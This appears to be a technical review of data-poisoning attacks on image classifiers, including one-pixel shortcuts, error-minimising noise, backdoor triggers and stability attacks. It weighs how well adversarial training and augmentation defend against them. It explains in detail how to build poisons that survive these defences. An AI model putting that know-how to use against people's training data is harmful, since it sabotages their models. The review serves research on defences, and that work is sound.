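Tao and colleagues showed that the effect of adversarial training depends heavily on which changes to the images the trainer allows. They used a two-class version of Shah and colleagues' dataset, in which each image joins a digit to a photograph and either part reveals the class. Networks trained normally on these images learn only the digit. Shah and colleagues had found that networks still learned only the digit after adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 over the whole image.

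Tao and colleagues let the adversary change the digit by any amount but not alter the photograph. They then tested the networks on images with random digits, where only the photograph was informative and guessing would score 50%. A ResNet-50 scored 48.9% after ordinary training, 49.2% after adversarial training with the earlier budget and 88.6% with the new one. Two other networks gave similar results.

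This supports the idea that a shortcut survives if the adversary can't reach it. But it is limited as a practical defence because the trainer has to know where the shortcut is, and a trainer who knew the position of the poisoned pixel in each class could just paint over it.

### What happens with L2 budgets

An L2 budget lets the adversary concentrate the whole change on one pixel. If the shortcut survives because its change to the pixel exceeds the L-infinity budget, a large enough L2 budget should remove it. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with three L2 budgets, and the table shows its percentage accuracy on clean test images.

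| Training | Clean images | One-pixel shortcut | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| L2 budget 0.5 | 87.68 | 43.26 | 71.00 |
| L2 budget 1 | 82.58 | 50.29 | 81.75 |
| L2 budget 2 | 73.45 | 73.70 | 74.51 |

Wu and colleagues don't calculate how large a budget the pixel requires, but each of its three values can change by at most 1, so the L2 size of the change is at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Only the budget of 2 is certain to cover it, and only at that budget do the one-pixel images give about the same accuracy as clean ones, 73.70% against 73.45%. The defence removes the shortcut at this budget, but the network is about 20 points less accurate than one trained normally on clean data.

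The results for the smaller budgets are harder to explain. The average L2 size of the pixel change is at least 0.87, because the distance summed over the three channels averages at least 1.5 and the L2 size is at least that sum divided by $\sqrt{3}$. A budget of 0.5 is therefore too small to restore a typical image, yet it raises accuracy from 15.56% to 43.26%. The adversary may be able to confuse the network without fully restoring the image. It can move a frog's pixel part of the way towards a natural colour, and the same pixel in a truck picture part of the way towards the frog's colour.

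By this reasoning, a budget of 1 should be enough to make any two colours meet, because they are at most 1.73 apart and each can move by 1. But accuracy was still 32 points lower than with clean images.

L2 size can't fully explain why the one-pixel shortcut survives adversarial training. At full strength, error-minimising noise has an L2 size of 1.74, practically the same as the largest possible one-pixel change, yet it lowered accuracy by less than a point under adversarial training with an L2 budget of 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts on the whole image and so weakens global signals more than local ones. This describes the pattern, but the L2 budget also allows the adversary to put its whole change into one pixel. Perhaps the gradient search tends to spread its changes too widely, but Wu and colleagues didn't examine the changes it found.

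### Does adversarial training make the pixel more attractive?

Adversarial training may also push the network to rely on the pixel. In ordinary training, the network can fit the poisoned images almost perfectly using either the pixel or the object, and it uses the pixel because that is easier to learn.

The two solutions are no longer equally good under adversarial training. A network that classifies by the object makes many mistakes when an adversary can alter the image, like Weng and colleagues' network with its 48.9%. The adversary can't change the pixel enough to mislead a network that reads it, so that network should make almost no mistakes, and the training objective favours it.

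Clean accuracy fell from 15.56% to 11.08%, and from 15.35% to 11.77% in the replication, as this argument predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because accuracy was already close to the 10% expected from guessing and could not have fallen much.

Research on natural shortcuts gives more support. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with them. Adversarial training penalises this model for large weights, and the type of penalty depends on the norm:

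- With an L2 budget, the penalty grows with the Euclidean length of the weights. Spreading the weight over more features makes this length smaller, so the model gains by using the spurious features too. The adversary then has to divide its budget among more features.
- With an L-infinity budget, the penalty grows with the sum of the absolute weights. The adversary can change every feature at once at no extra cost, so adding spurious features doesn't help unless they have a larger scale than the core ones. A feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output.

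The pixel is a feature with a very large scale, so the theory predicts that L-infinity training will increase reliance on it. The need to divide the budget may also explain why L2 training with a budget of 1 didn't stop the network from relying on the pixel. An adversary that cancels the pixel has little budget left to attack the object, so a network that uses both is harder to fool.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five photo datasets. The adversarially trained networks relied more on the background, especially those trained with L2 budgets.

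The effect isn't universal. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that L-infinity perturbations can make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature if that feature matches the label in only a moderate share of the training data, or if the match is very strong but the core feature is easy to learn. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers and synthetic data.

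One-pixel images meet neither condition. Every training image has the pixel of its class, and a linear model can separate the classes much more easily by the pixel than by the object. For data like these, the analysis by Wang and colleagues also suggests more reliance on the shortcut.

### Evidence from backdoor triggers

Backdoor attacks test small, conspicuous marks more directly. Weng and colleagues put a trigger in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from one class, and left the labels correct. They then measured how often the trained network assigned test images from other classes to that class when the images had the trigger. The table gives this success rate in per cent.

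| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 pixels | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 31.1 | 69.8 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 pixels | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| MNIST, one pixel | 12.2 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet, 21 × 21 pixels | 3.9 | 65.4 |

Adversarial training more than doubled the success rate of the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. It also made small amounts of poison much more effective. With the larger trigger in 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%.

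A network can fit correctly labeled images without the trigger, because it can also learn the object. The increase probably occurs because adversarial training makes many of the object's features less useful, which makes the trigger more useful by comparison. Weng and colleagues give a similar explanation. They looked at which parts of an image most affected the output and concluded that the adversarially trained network relied more on robust features, and that the trigger provided one.

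The evidence for this cause is thin. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the explanation rested on a single example image. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, which summarizes the reviews, instead supports a narrower interpretation of the results, that robust networks rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that consistently appear with one class.

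Something other than robustness can also make a network more sensitive to a trigger. When Weng and colleagues added denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, the trigger's success rate rose to 99.6%, although the network remained completely vulnerable to adversarial examples. The same layers lowered the success rate on MNIST.

Later work found that the budget and the type of change both matter. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) put a 3-by-3 checkerboard trigger in 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. As the L-infinity budget grew to 12/255, the trigger's success rate rose to 100%. At 16/255, it fell almost to zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%. They conclude that the earlier finding was incomplete because it didn't cover larger budgets.

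The reason for this sudden fall is unclear, since a change of 16/255 is probably still too small to erase a checkerboard. Wu and colleagues tested L-infinity training on the one-pixel shortcut only at 8/255, so their results don't show whether a similar fall would happen at a larger budget. However, an important difference is that most images in the backdoor data have no trigger, so the network has to learn the objects anyway, whereas every image in a one-pixel dataset is marked.

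Gao and colleagues had more success with spatial adversarial training, in which the adversary shifts and distorts the image instead of changing pixel values. It reduced the checkerboard attack's success rate to about zero and kept clean accuracy at about 85%. It didn't work against a faint picture blended into the whole image, but L-infinity training did, with a budget of only 4/255. As with availability poisons, L-infinity training at the usual budgets works against faint marks over the whole image but not against small, strong ones.

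With these qualifications, the general finding has held up. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes this research as showing that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

### Adversaries that change only a few pixels

The obvious remedy is to match the budget to the poison. With an L0 budget of one pixel, the adversary could restore the poisoned pixel's original colour, however much the poison had changed it. The clean image would then lie within the budget, and the guarantee from Tao and colleagues would apply. An L1 budget, which limits the sum of the changes, would always cover the pixel if set to 3, because each of the pixel's three colour values can change by at most 1.

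Neither Wu and colleagues nor Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried adversarial training with L0 or L1 budgets, so their results don't show how well it would work. Both groups recovered much more accuracy with other methods, such as stronger random changes to the images or a projection that removes the pixel.

A sparse budget might reduce accuracy less than the L2 budget of 2. The L2 budget also lets the adversary change all 3,072 values by about 9/255 each, slightly more than the usual L-infinity budget, which probably contributes to the low accuracy on clean data. An L1 budget of 3 spread evenly over the image would change each value by only about 0.25/255. The adversary could still do serious damage by concentrating the change on a few important pixels, but it couldn't alter the whole picture much.

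There are two reasons for caution. In Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, L1 training increases reliance on spurious features, as L2 training does, so a budget that is too small could make the problem worse. The search would also take a lot of computation, because finding the most harmful pixel by trial and error, even with only eight colours, means testing 8,192 versions of each CIFAR-10 image every time it comes up in training. Wu and colleagues used ten gradient steps. Using gradients to select a few promising pixels would be faster but might miss the poisoned one.

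## Can a faint perturbation over the whole image also survive adversarial training?

The one-pixel shortcut falls outside the guarantee behind adversarial training because it changes one pixel by a very large amount. A poisoner who keeps every pixel value within 8/255 of the original is much more constrained, but several groups have built noise of this size that still harms adversarially trained models. Most of it works only when the trainer's perturbation budget is at most about half the poisoner's. When the budgets are equal, the strongest noise lowers accuracy by about 15 points, and none brings the model close to chance accuracy.

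The most useful evidence is a 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, who poisoned CIFAR-10 with different kinds of noise, all limited to 8/255, and trained a ResNet-18 on each version at each of four adversarial budgets. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for the poisons most relevant here.

| Training images | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
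| Error-minimising noise | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| Entangled features | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| Mutual-information poison | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

At a training budget of 4/255, ordinary error-minimising noise has lost nearly all its effect, but the robust version still lowers accuracy by 50 points and the stable version by 60. At 6/255, these drops shrink to 6 points and 1 point. A trainer who suspects either version can therefore raise the budget from 4/255 to 6/255, which lowers accuracy on clean data by only about 2 points.

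### Robust and stable error-minimising noise

Fu, He and colleagues introduced robust error-minimising noise in 2022. The original noise lowers the loss of a surrogate that nobody attacks, so nothing in its construction prepares it for a trainer who alters the images again. The robust version adds that trainer to the poisoner's calculation:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho_u}\ \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho_a}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+a_i),\,y_i\big)$$

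Here $\delta_i$ is the poisoner's noise, with budget $\rho_u$, and $a_i$ is the change made by a simulated adversary, with budget $\rho_a$. For each image, the poisoner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the adversary has raised it as much as its budget allows. The poisoner then updates the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss further, and repeats both steps.

The simulated adversary's perturbation radius $\rho_a$ has to be smaller than the noise's radius $\rho_u$. Otherwise the adversary could remove the noise completely, leaving nothing to optimise. A common choice is 8/255 for the noise and 4/255 for the adversary, which fits the point at which the noise stops working in the comparison.

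Liu, Xu and colleagues published the stable version in 2024. It trains the noise against random changes instead of adversarial ones, which take longer to compute. In the comparison, it beats the robust version under ordinary training and under adversarial training with the two smaller budgets.

### The min-max-min objective

In 2024, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the surrogate behind robust error-minimising noise isn't robust itself. Because the noise has the larger budget, it can more than make up for the adversary's changes, and the surrogate ends up training on images that are about as easy as those in the original method. The trainer's network, by contrast, will be robust. They therefore changed the order of the steps, so that the adversary moves last:

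1. Find noise within 8/255 that lowers the surrogate's loss on each image, with no adversary involved.
2. Find the adversarial change within 4/255 that raises the loss most on the noisy images.
3. Update the surrogate's weights to lower the loss on the result, as in ordinary adversarial training.

They also added a term that pushes the surrogate towards ignorance of the clean images. For each clean image $x$ with $K$ possible classes, it penalises

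$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_\theta(x)_k-\frac1K\Big)^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)_k$ is the probability the surrogate gives to class $k$. The penalty is zero when every class gets the same probability. This makes the surrogate resemble the model the poisoner wants the trainer to end up with, one that reads the noise and can only guess without it.

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent after adversarial training at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 was the surrogate for both poisons.

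| Network | Clean images | Robust error-minimising noise | Min-max-min noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 23.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79 | 40.65 | 19.30 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21 | 48.39 | 18.67 |
| VGG-16 | 87.51 | 65.23 | 37.78 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27 | 82.38 | 72.42 |

The new noise does far more damage than the robust version on four of the five networks, but DenseNet-121 loses only 11 points of accuracy. When Fang and colleagues used DenseNet-121 as the surrogate instead, its accuracy fell to 58.66%, but ResNet-18's rose to 58.77%. This dependence on the surrogate is a weakness, because the poisoner doesn't know which network the trainer will use.

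The advantage was smaller for larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 31.64% with the min-max-min noise, 41.66% with the robust noise, and 66.62% with clean images.

Fang and colleagues tested their method only against training budgets up to 4/255, half the size of their noise, and Zhu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. It could fail at a budget of 6/255, as the robust and stable versions do, or it could still work at that budget.

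The poisoned images were still of some use when mixed with clean ones. With 80% of the images poisoned and a training budget of 4/255, accuracy was 84.84%, compared with 79.41% from training on the clean 20% alone. With ordinary error-minimising noise on the same share of images, it was 89.41%, practically the same as when all the images were clean, so adversarial training had made those images fully usable.

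### How large does the poison have to be?

Zhu and colleagues state as a rule that robust and stable noise work only when the training budget is less than half the poison budget. In their own results, though, both kinds still work when it is exactly half. They start to fail at a training budget somewhere between 4/255 and 6/255.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* offers a theory of when a shortcut should survive adversarial training. During training, the adversary can change each poisoned image into any image within its perturbation budget. If a linear model can correctly classify all the images the adversary could produce this way, the shortcut survives any change the adversary can make.

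One theorem concerns the difference between the two budgets. Suppose noise of size $\epsilon$ is enough to make a dataset linearly separable. Then for any training budget $\eta$, there is a poison of size $\epsilon+\eta$ that stays linearly separable whatever the adversary does. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, the reason is short. Let $w$ be the weights that separate the data with noise $\delta$. The poisoner moves every pixel value a further $\eta$ in the direction that helps the correct class, and the adversary then makes a change $a$ of at most $\eta$ per value:

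$$y\,w\cdot\big(x+\delta+\eta\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)+a\big)\ \ge\ y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)+\eta\sum_j|w_j|-\eta\sum_j|w_j|$$

The last two terms cancel, so the score is at least as good as it was before the poisoner or the trainer made the extra move. The poisoner needs a large enough perturbation budget to cover the trainer's whole budget plus the shortcut.

To see how much noise a shortcut needs, *Detection and Defense* trained linear models on CIFAR-10 with noise of different sizes. The models fitted 46.53% of the clean images. With ordinary error-minimising noise, they fitted 93.15% at 2/255, 99.87% at 4/255 and 99.99% at 8/255. On this account, a poison of 8/255 should fail against adversarial training at 6/255, because the remaining 2/255 isn't enough for the shortcut. A poison of 16/255 should be able to survive training at 8/255, and an earlier group had reported one that did.

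The other theorem is about the ratio. If the images have enough pixels, a class-wise poison of at most four times the training budget is sufficient. *Detection and Defense* points to training at 2/255 as confirmation, since three poisons of 8/255 kept accuracy below 30% there. But the theorem has a condition, which for $N$ images with $d$ values each and $C$ classes is

$$e^{-d\epsilon^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC}$$

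where $\epsilon$ is now the training budget. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, 50,000 images and ten classes, this holds only if the training budget is at least about 48/255. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment. It has more to offer for larger photographs. For the 130,000 training images in the 100-class ImageNet subset, at 224 × 224 pixels, a training budget of about 7.7/255 is enough, and the poison could then be about 31/255.

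Both theorems prove that a suitable poison exists, but not that any particular poison is suitable. A poison also doesn't have to be linearly separable to resist adversarial training. Linear models fitted only 78.49% of the images with robust error-minimising noise at 8/255, yet this noise resists adversarial training better than the noise they fitted almost perfectly.

It's also unclear whether the ratio of the poison's size to the training budget matters more than the difference between them. The experiments keep the poison at 8/255 and vary only the training budget, which changes both the ratio and the difference. Testing poisons of, say, 4/255 and 16/255 against several training budgets would separate their effects.

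### How much depends on the training recipe?

*Detection and Defense* tested a wider range of training budgets than the 2026 comparison but did not use random crops or flips. All figures are clean accuracy in per cent.

| Training budget (/255) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 10.09 | 10.13 | 18.64 | 69.92 | 76.53 | 72.13 | 67.23 | 61.70 |
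| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.30 | 28.50 | 33.74 | 46.01 | 76.69 | 72.19 | 63.16 | 53.34 |

Accuracy rises sharply over a narrow range of budgets and peaks at 6/255. It then declines because a larger budget also destroys more of what the network could learn from the object. The best budget is smaller than the poison's perturbation, as in the earlier tests with L2 budgets.

Small differences in procedure have large effects near the jump. For ordinary error-minimising noise and a training budget of 2/255, *Detection and Defense* measured 10.13%, Zhu and colleagues 52.81% and Fang and colleagues 71.43%. For robust error-minimising noise at the same budget, all three results are between 28% and 31%. At 4/255, where the robust noise is closer to its own limit, they range from 39% to 48%.

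Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adversarially trained on images with robust error-minimising noise, using different settings from the noise's inventors, and reached 87.07% accuracy, compared with 87.16% on clean images. They cite this as a sign of how brittle such datasets are. But they trained with a budget of 8/255, equal to the poison's, and Zhu and colleagues also found no damage at that budget. The larger budget alone could explain the recovery. The result refutes the idea that the noise resists adversarial training in general, but it doesn't conflict with the low accuracy at 4/255.

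### Entangled features

In 2023, Wen, Zhao and colleagues published a poison that makes the object harder to learn instead of adding a shortcut. The poisoner uses an adversarially trained feature extractor to find the centre of each class, which is the average of its images' features. The poisoner then adds noise that pushes each image's features away from the centre of its own class, so that the classes overlap.

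Compared with clean data, this method lowers accuracy by 10.6 points at a training budget of 2/255, 11.8 at 4/255, 10.7 at 6/255 and 9.4 at 8/255. The drop hardly depends on the training budget, unlike the drop from every other poison in the table. These figures, from Zhu and colleagues, don't support their description of the method as ineffective against small training budgets.

A likely reason is that the adversary can push an image further in the direction the poisoner moved it. If the poisoner has shifted a cat image by 8/255 towards the dogs, an adversary with the same budget can undo the shift or double it. Adversarial training uses the worst case, so the network has to learn to classify cat images up to 16/255 away from the originals. The guarantee still holds, because the loss on clean images can't exceed the worst-case loss, but the poison has made the worst case too difficult for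 the network to reach a low loss.

The same noise barely affects ordinary training, which still produces a network with 91.96% accuracy. A trainer with a few clean test images would notice that adversarial training was lowering accuracy and turn it off.

Fang and colleagues found no effect. Their ResNet-18 scored 89.52% after adversarial training on entangled features at 4/255 and 89.51% after adversarial training on clean data. Zhu and colleagues, however, measured a loss of nearly 12 points. *Detection and Defense* reports 73.61% under adversarial training, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues, but the two papers share authors. The groups may have generated the noise with different settings; Fang and colleagues used an adversarial budget of 4/255.

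### The mutual-information poison

Zhu and colleagues derived a poison from their theory of mutual information, and it does the most damage of the poisons they compared at 6/255 and 8/255. To make it, they alternate between two steps. They train a ResNet-18 surrogate on the poisoned images with the usual cross-entropy loss, then adjust the noise to make the surrogate's features more alike within each class and less alike between classes.

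The main part of the loss for image $j$ compares it with the other images in its batch:

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j}\exp(g_j\cdot g_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(g_j\cdot g_k/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $g_j$ is the image's feature vector and $\tau$ is 0.1. The product $g_j\cdot g_k$ serves as a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the image is compared with one image from its own class and one from another. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the noise raises the same-class similarity to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.0003.

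A second term, with a weight of 0.1, reduces the Euclidean distances between features but contributes little. Under ordinary training, removing it changed clean accuracy from 9.95% to 10.09%, while removing the similarity term raised accuracy to 51.65%. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 3.6 hours on one GPU, roughly 1.5 times as long as generating error-minimising noise. The ImageNet subset takes 45 hours.

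At an adversarial training budget of 6/255, the network reaches 45.55% accuracy, 42 points below one trained on clean data, while every other poison compared leaves it above 76%. At 8/255 the drop is 14.5 points. This is surprising because the procedure doesn't train the surrogate adversarially, and Fang and colleagues had argued that a robust surrogate was essential. Zhu and colleagues ablated the loss function only under ordinary training, so it isn't known which part of it makes the noise survive adversarial training.

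This poison weakens the rule of half but does not overturn the pattern behind it. Its effect also shrinks steadily as the adversarial training budget approaches the poison's budget, and a classifier with 70.56% accuracy is usable for many purposes. The figures come from one network and one dataset, and no other group has repeated them in the work discussed here.

### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to give this kind of noise a firmer theoretical basis. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution. If two classes overlap so that some images are equally likely to belong to either, even the best possible classifier gets half of those images wrong.

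Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from the training set. For each image, they take a weighted vote among the labels of the other images, giving more weight to those with similar ResNet-18 features. If the winning label gets 70% of the weight, the image's error is 0.3, and the estimate is the average over all images. They then change the pixels in small steps to raise this average, keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, and a ResNet-18 trained normally on the changed images had 28.12% accuracy on clean test images.

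Under adversarial training, the network scored 74.5%, which the paper reports as 21.5 points below training on the original images. The implied baseline of 96.0% can only be ordinary training on clean data, for which the paper reports about 95% elsewhere. In the 2026 comparison, adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 91.95% even with a budget of 2/255. Much of the 21.5-point gap therefore comes from adversarial training itself and would appear without any poison. If the network was trained with the common budget of 8/255, a fair baseline is about 85%, and the noise itself lowers accuracy by roughly 11 points. That drop is similar to the one from entangled features and a little smaller than the one from the mutual-information poison.

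The word "provably" covers only the theorem's result that, with small enough steps, the procedure never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the training images. The theorem sets no limit on how well a network trained on those images will classify clean ones, which is what a data owner wants to know.

### Filters and colour shifts

Other poisons spread over the whole image but drop the 8/255 limit. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi introduced one, CUDA, in 2023. It randomly generates a different small filter for each class and applies it to every image in that class, which blurs the images slightly. The network learns to recognise the filter.

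A blur can look mild and still change some pixel values a lot. Suppose a row of pixels goes from white (255) to black (0), and each value is replaced with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The last white pixel becomes 170, a change of 85/255, which is more than ten times the usual budget of 8/255. The plain areas on either side don't change. An adversary limited to the usual budget can't undo the blur at the edge, for much the same reason that it can't undo the one-pixel shortcut.

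*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two perturbations. The first is spatial noise of up to 8/255 that makes each image look, to five saved versions of a ResNet-18, like the class three places further down the list. The second is a colour shift that adds one number to all the red values in a class's images, another to all the green values and a third to all the blue values.

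Particle swarm optimisation searches for the best three numbers for the shift by repeatedly moving ten candidates towards the best ones found so far. Visual similarity scores limit the shift. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, imposes no penalty above 20 decibels, which would allow a shift of about 26/255 in every value. The other scores may keep the shift smaller, but the method does not cap it at 8/255.

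The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 under adversarial training, as clean accuracy in per cent.

| Poison | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 69.72 | 65.58 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 59.12 | 63.54 |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 32.43 | 65.03 |
| CUDA | 49.32 | 46.80 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 40.28 | 43.74 |
| Dual-branch poison | 24.96 | 21.72 |

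The dual-branch poison does the most damage on both networks. Stable error-minimising noise is half as effective on VGG-19 as its ResNet-18 result would suggest, which is another sign that noise made with one surrogate may not work on other networks. CUDA's effect does not weaken in this way on VGG-19. Without a defence, CUDA reduces ResNet-18's accuracy to 25.48%, so adversarial training recovers about 24 percentage points.

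Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 78.91% accuracy with the spatial noise alone and 42.47% with the colour shift alone. Combining the two lowered accuracy to 40.70%, and optimising both against several saved networks lowered it to about 24%. The poison therefore survives adversarial training almost entirely because of the colour shift, so it is not evidence that noise within 8/255 can survive too.

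These results also can't be compared directly with those of Zhu and colleagues, because the adversary was probably different. Wang and colleagues used the default settings of the defence that Tao and colleagues published in 2021. Their figures of 40.28% for the one-pixel shortcut and 69.72% for error-minimising noise are close to the 43.26% and 71.00% that Wu and colleagues got with an L2 budget of 0.5, and far from the 11.08% and 83.02% that Wu and colleagues got with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An L2 budget of 0.5 is very small compared with a colour shift over the whole image, since even full-strength noise of 8/255 has more than three times that L2 norm. The dual-branch poison may well survive the usual L-infinity training too, if its shifts are much larger than 8/255, but this test doesn't establish that.

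### Stability attacks

Every poison described so far is meant to lower accuracy on clean images. A poisoner can instead try to weaken the resistance to altered test images that adversarial training is designed to provide. Tao, Feng and colleagues called this a stability attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022).

Their noise makes the images easier to classify. They adversarially train a network for ten epochs with a small budget of 2/255, then change each training image by up to 8/255 to lower that network's loss. The trainer uses adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255. The table compares the resulting models, in per cent. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

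| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean training images | Clean accuracy, poisoned training images | Robust accuracy, clean training images | Robust accuracy, poisoned training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 46.99 | 35.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

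Clean accuracy rises on all four datasets, so a trainer who checked only clean accuracy would think the data unusually good. The attack fails as availability poisoning, which aims to lower clean accuracy. Ordinary error-minimising noise hardly affects robustness in the same test, leaving it at 47.25% on CIFAR-10.

Tao and colleagues explain the effect with a two-class model much like the one in their earlier work, with one strong feature and many weak ones of average strength $\eta$. If the poisoner strengthens the weak features by the training budget $\epsilon$, the adversary in training can only reduce them to $\eta$. The best classifier therefore still relies on them, as it would after ordinary training on clean data. Test images are not poisoned, so their weak features start at $\eta$, and an attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can reverse them all.

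With $\eta=0.1$, 300 weak features and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, both this classifier and one that uses only the strong feature are almost perfect on clean data. Under attack, this classifier gets at most 0.003% right, while the one that uses only the strong feature still gets 99.9% right.

In this model, the smallest training budget that restores robustness is $\epsilon+\eta$, up from $\epsilon$. For any data and any poison of size $\epsilon$, a training budget of $2\epsilon$ includes every image the attacker can produce, because the clean image is at most $\epsilon$ from the poisoned one and the attacker can move it at most $\epsilon$ further. In practice, Tao and colleagues recommend a training budget of 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison budget, or 12/255 to 14/255 for noise of 8/255.

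## What removes the shortcut when adversarial training fails?

Adversarial training doesn't help against the one-pixel shortcut, but several defences that take less computation bring accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images back to between about 80% and 89%. Most of them work because the shortcut is confined to one place in the image. Some do little against faint noise spread over the whole image, which is a problem for a trainer who doesn't know which poison the images contain.

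### Hiding and moving the pixel

Data augmentation changes each training image at random each time the network uses it. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested three stronger kinds on a ResNet-18, in addition to the usual crops and flips. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image. Mixup blends two images and their labels. RandAugment applies a few random operations, such as rotating, shearing or recolouring the image. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

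| Training | Clean images | One-pixel shortcut | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| Mixup | 94.75 | 33.13 | 38.18 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 |
| Adversarial training | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 |
| Adversarial training and Cutout | 84.58 | 24.60 | 84.24 |
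| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 |

With RandAugment and Cutout together, the network reached 79.70% on the one-pixel data, 15 points less than with clean data. This conflicts with the abstract's claim that the shortcut "could not be erased by adversarial training and strong augmentations", which is true only in the sense that some of the damage remains. In the body of the paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is sensitive to Cutout and RandAugment, and attribute this to the difference between local and global signals.

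Cutout's standard square for CIFAR-10 is 16 pixels wide and can be centred anywhere in the image, so it covers a pixel near the middle 25% of the time and one in a corner about 6% of the time. When it covers the shortcut pixel, the network can lower its loss only by learning something about the object, as with the clean images in a partly poisoned dataset. The square moves each time an image is shown, so over 200 epochs the network sees nearly every image many times without its shortcut pixel.

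When noise covers the whole image, Cutout's square hides at most a quarter of it, and the rest still reveals the class. This is probably why Cutout raised accuracy by 46 points for the single-pixel shortcut but only 6 for error-minimising noise. Adding Cutout to RandAugment lowered accuracy for the noise, perhaps because the square hid part of the object and left enough of the noise visible.

RandAugment works on the pixel mainly by moving it, since the network relies much more on the pixel's position than on its colour.

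Mixup helps less because the shortcut pixels of both images stay in place, only fainter. The network is trained to predict the proportions of the blend, and it can do so from how faint the pixels are. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels according to area. The pixels don't show how large the rectangle is, so training pushes the network more toward using the image content. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, measured 76.40% accuracy on one-pixel data with CutMix, 67.94% with Cutout and 45.06% with Mixup. Qin and colleagues found the same order, with 64.72%, 52.98% and 49.27% respectively.

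Adding adversarial training to a good augmentation undoes much of the benefit. RandAugment alone gave 71.18% on the one-pixel data, but only 44.86% with adversarial training. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes the network more likely to rely on the pixel.

### Choosing the most harmful distortion

UEraser, a method from 2023, applies the worst-case principle of adversarial training to ordinary distortions. It distorts each image in several random ways and trains the network on the version with the highest loss. A distortion that breaks the shortcut raises the loss, so the method tends to select it.

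In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest version of UEraser reached 77.99% accuracy on one-pixel data. In 2026, Wang and colleagues got only 46.55% with it, and the standard deviation over three runs was 18 points, so it seems unreliable against one-pixel shortcuts.

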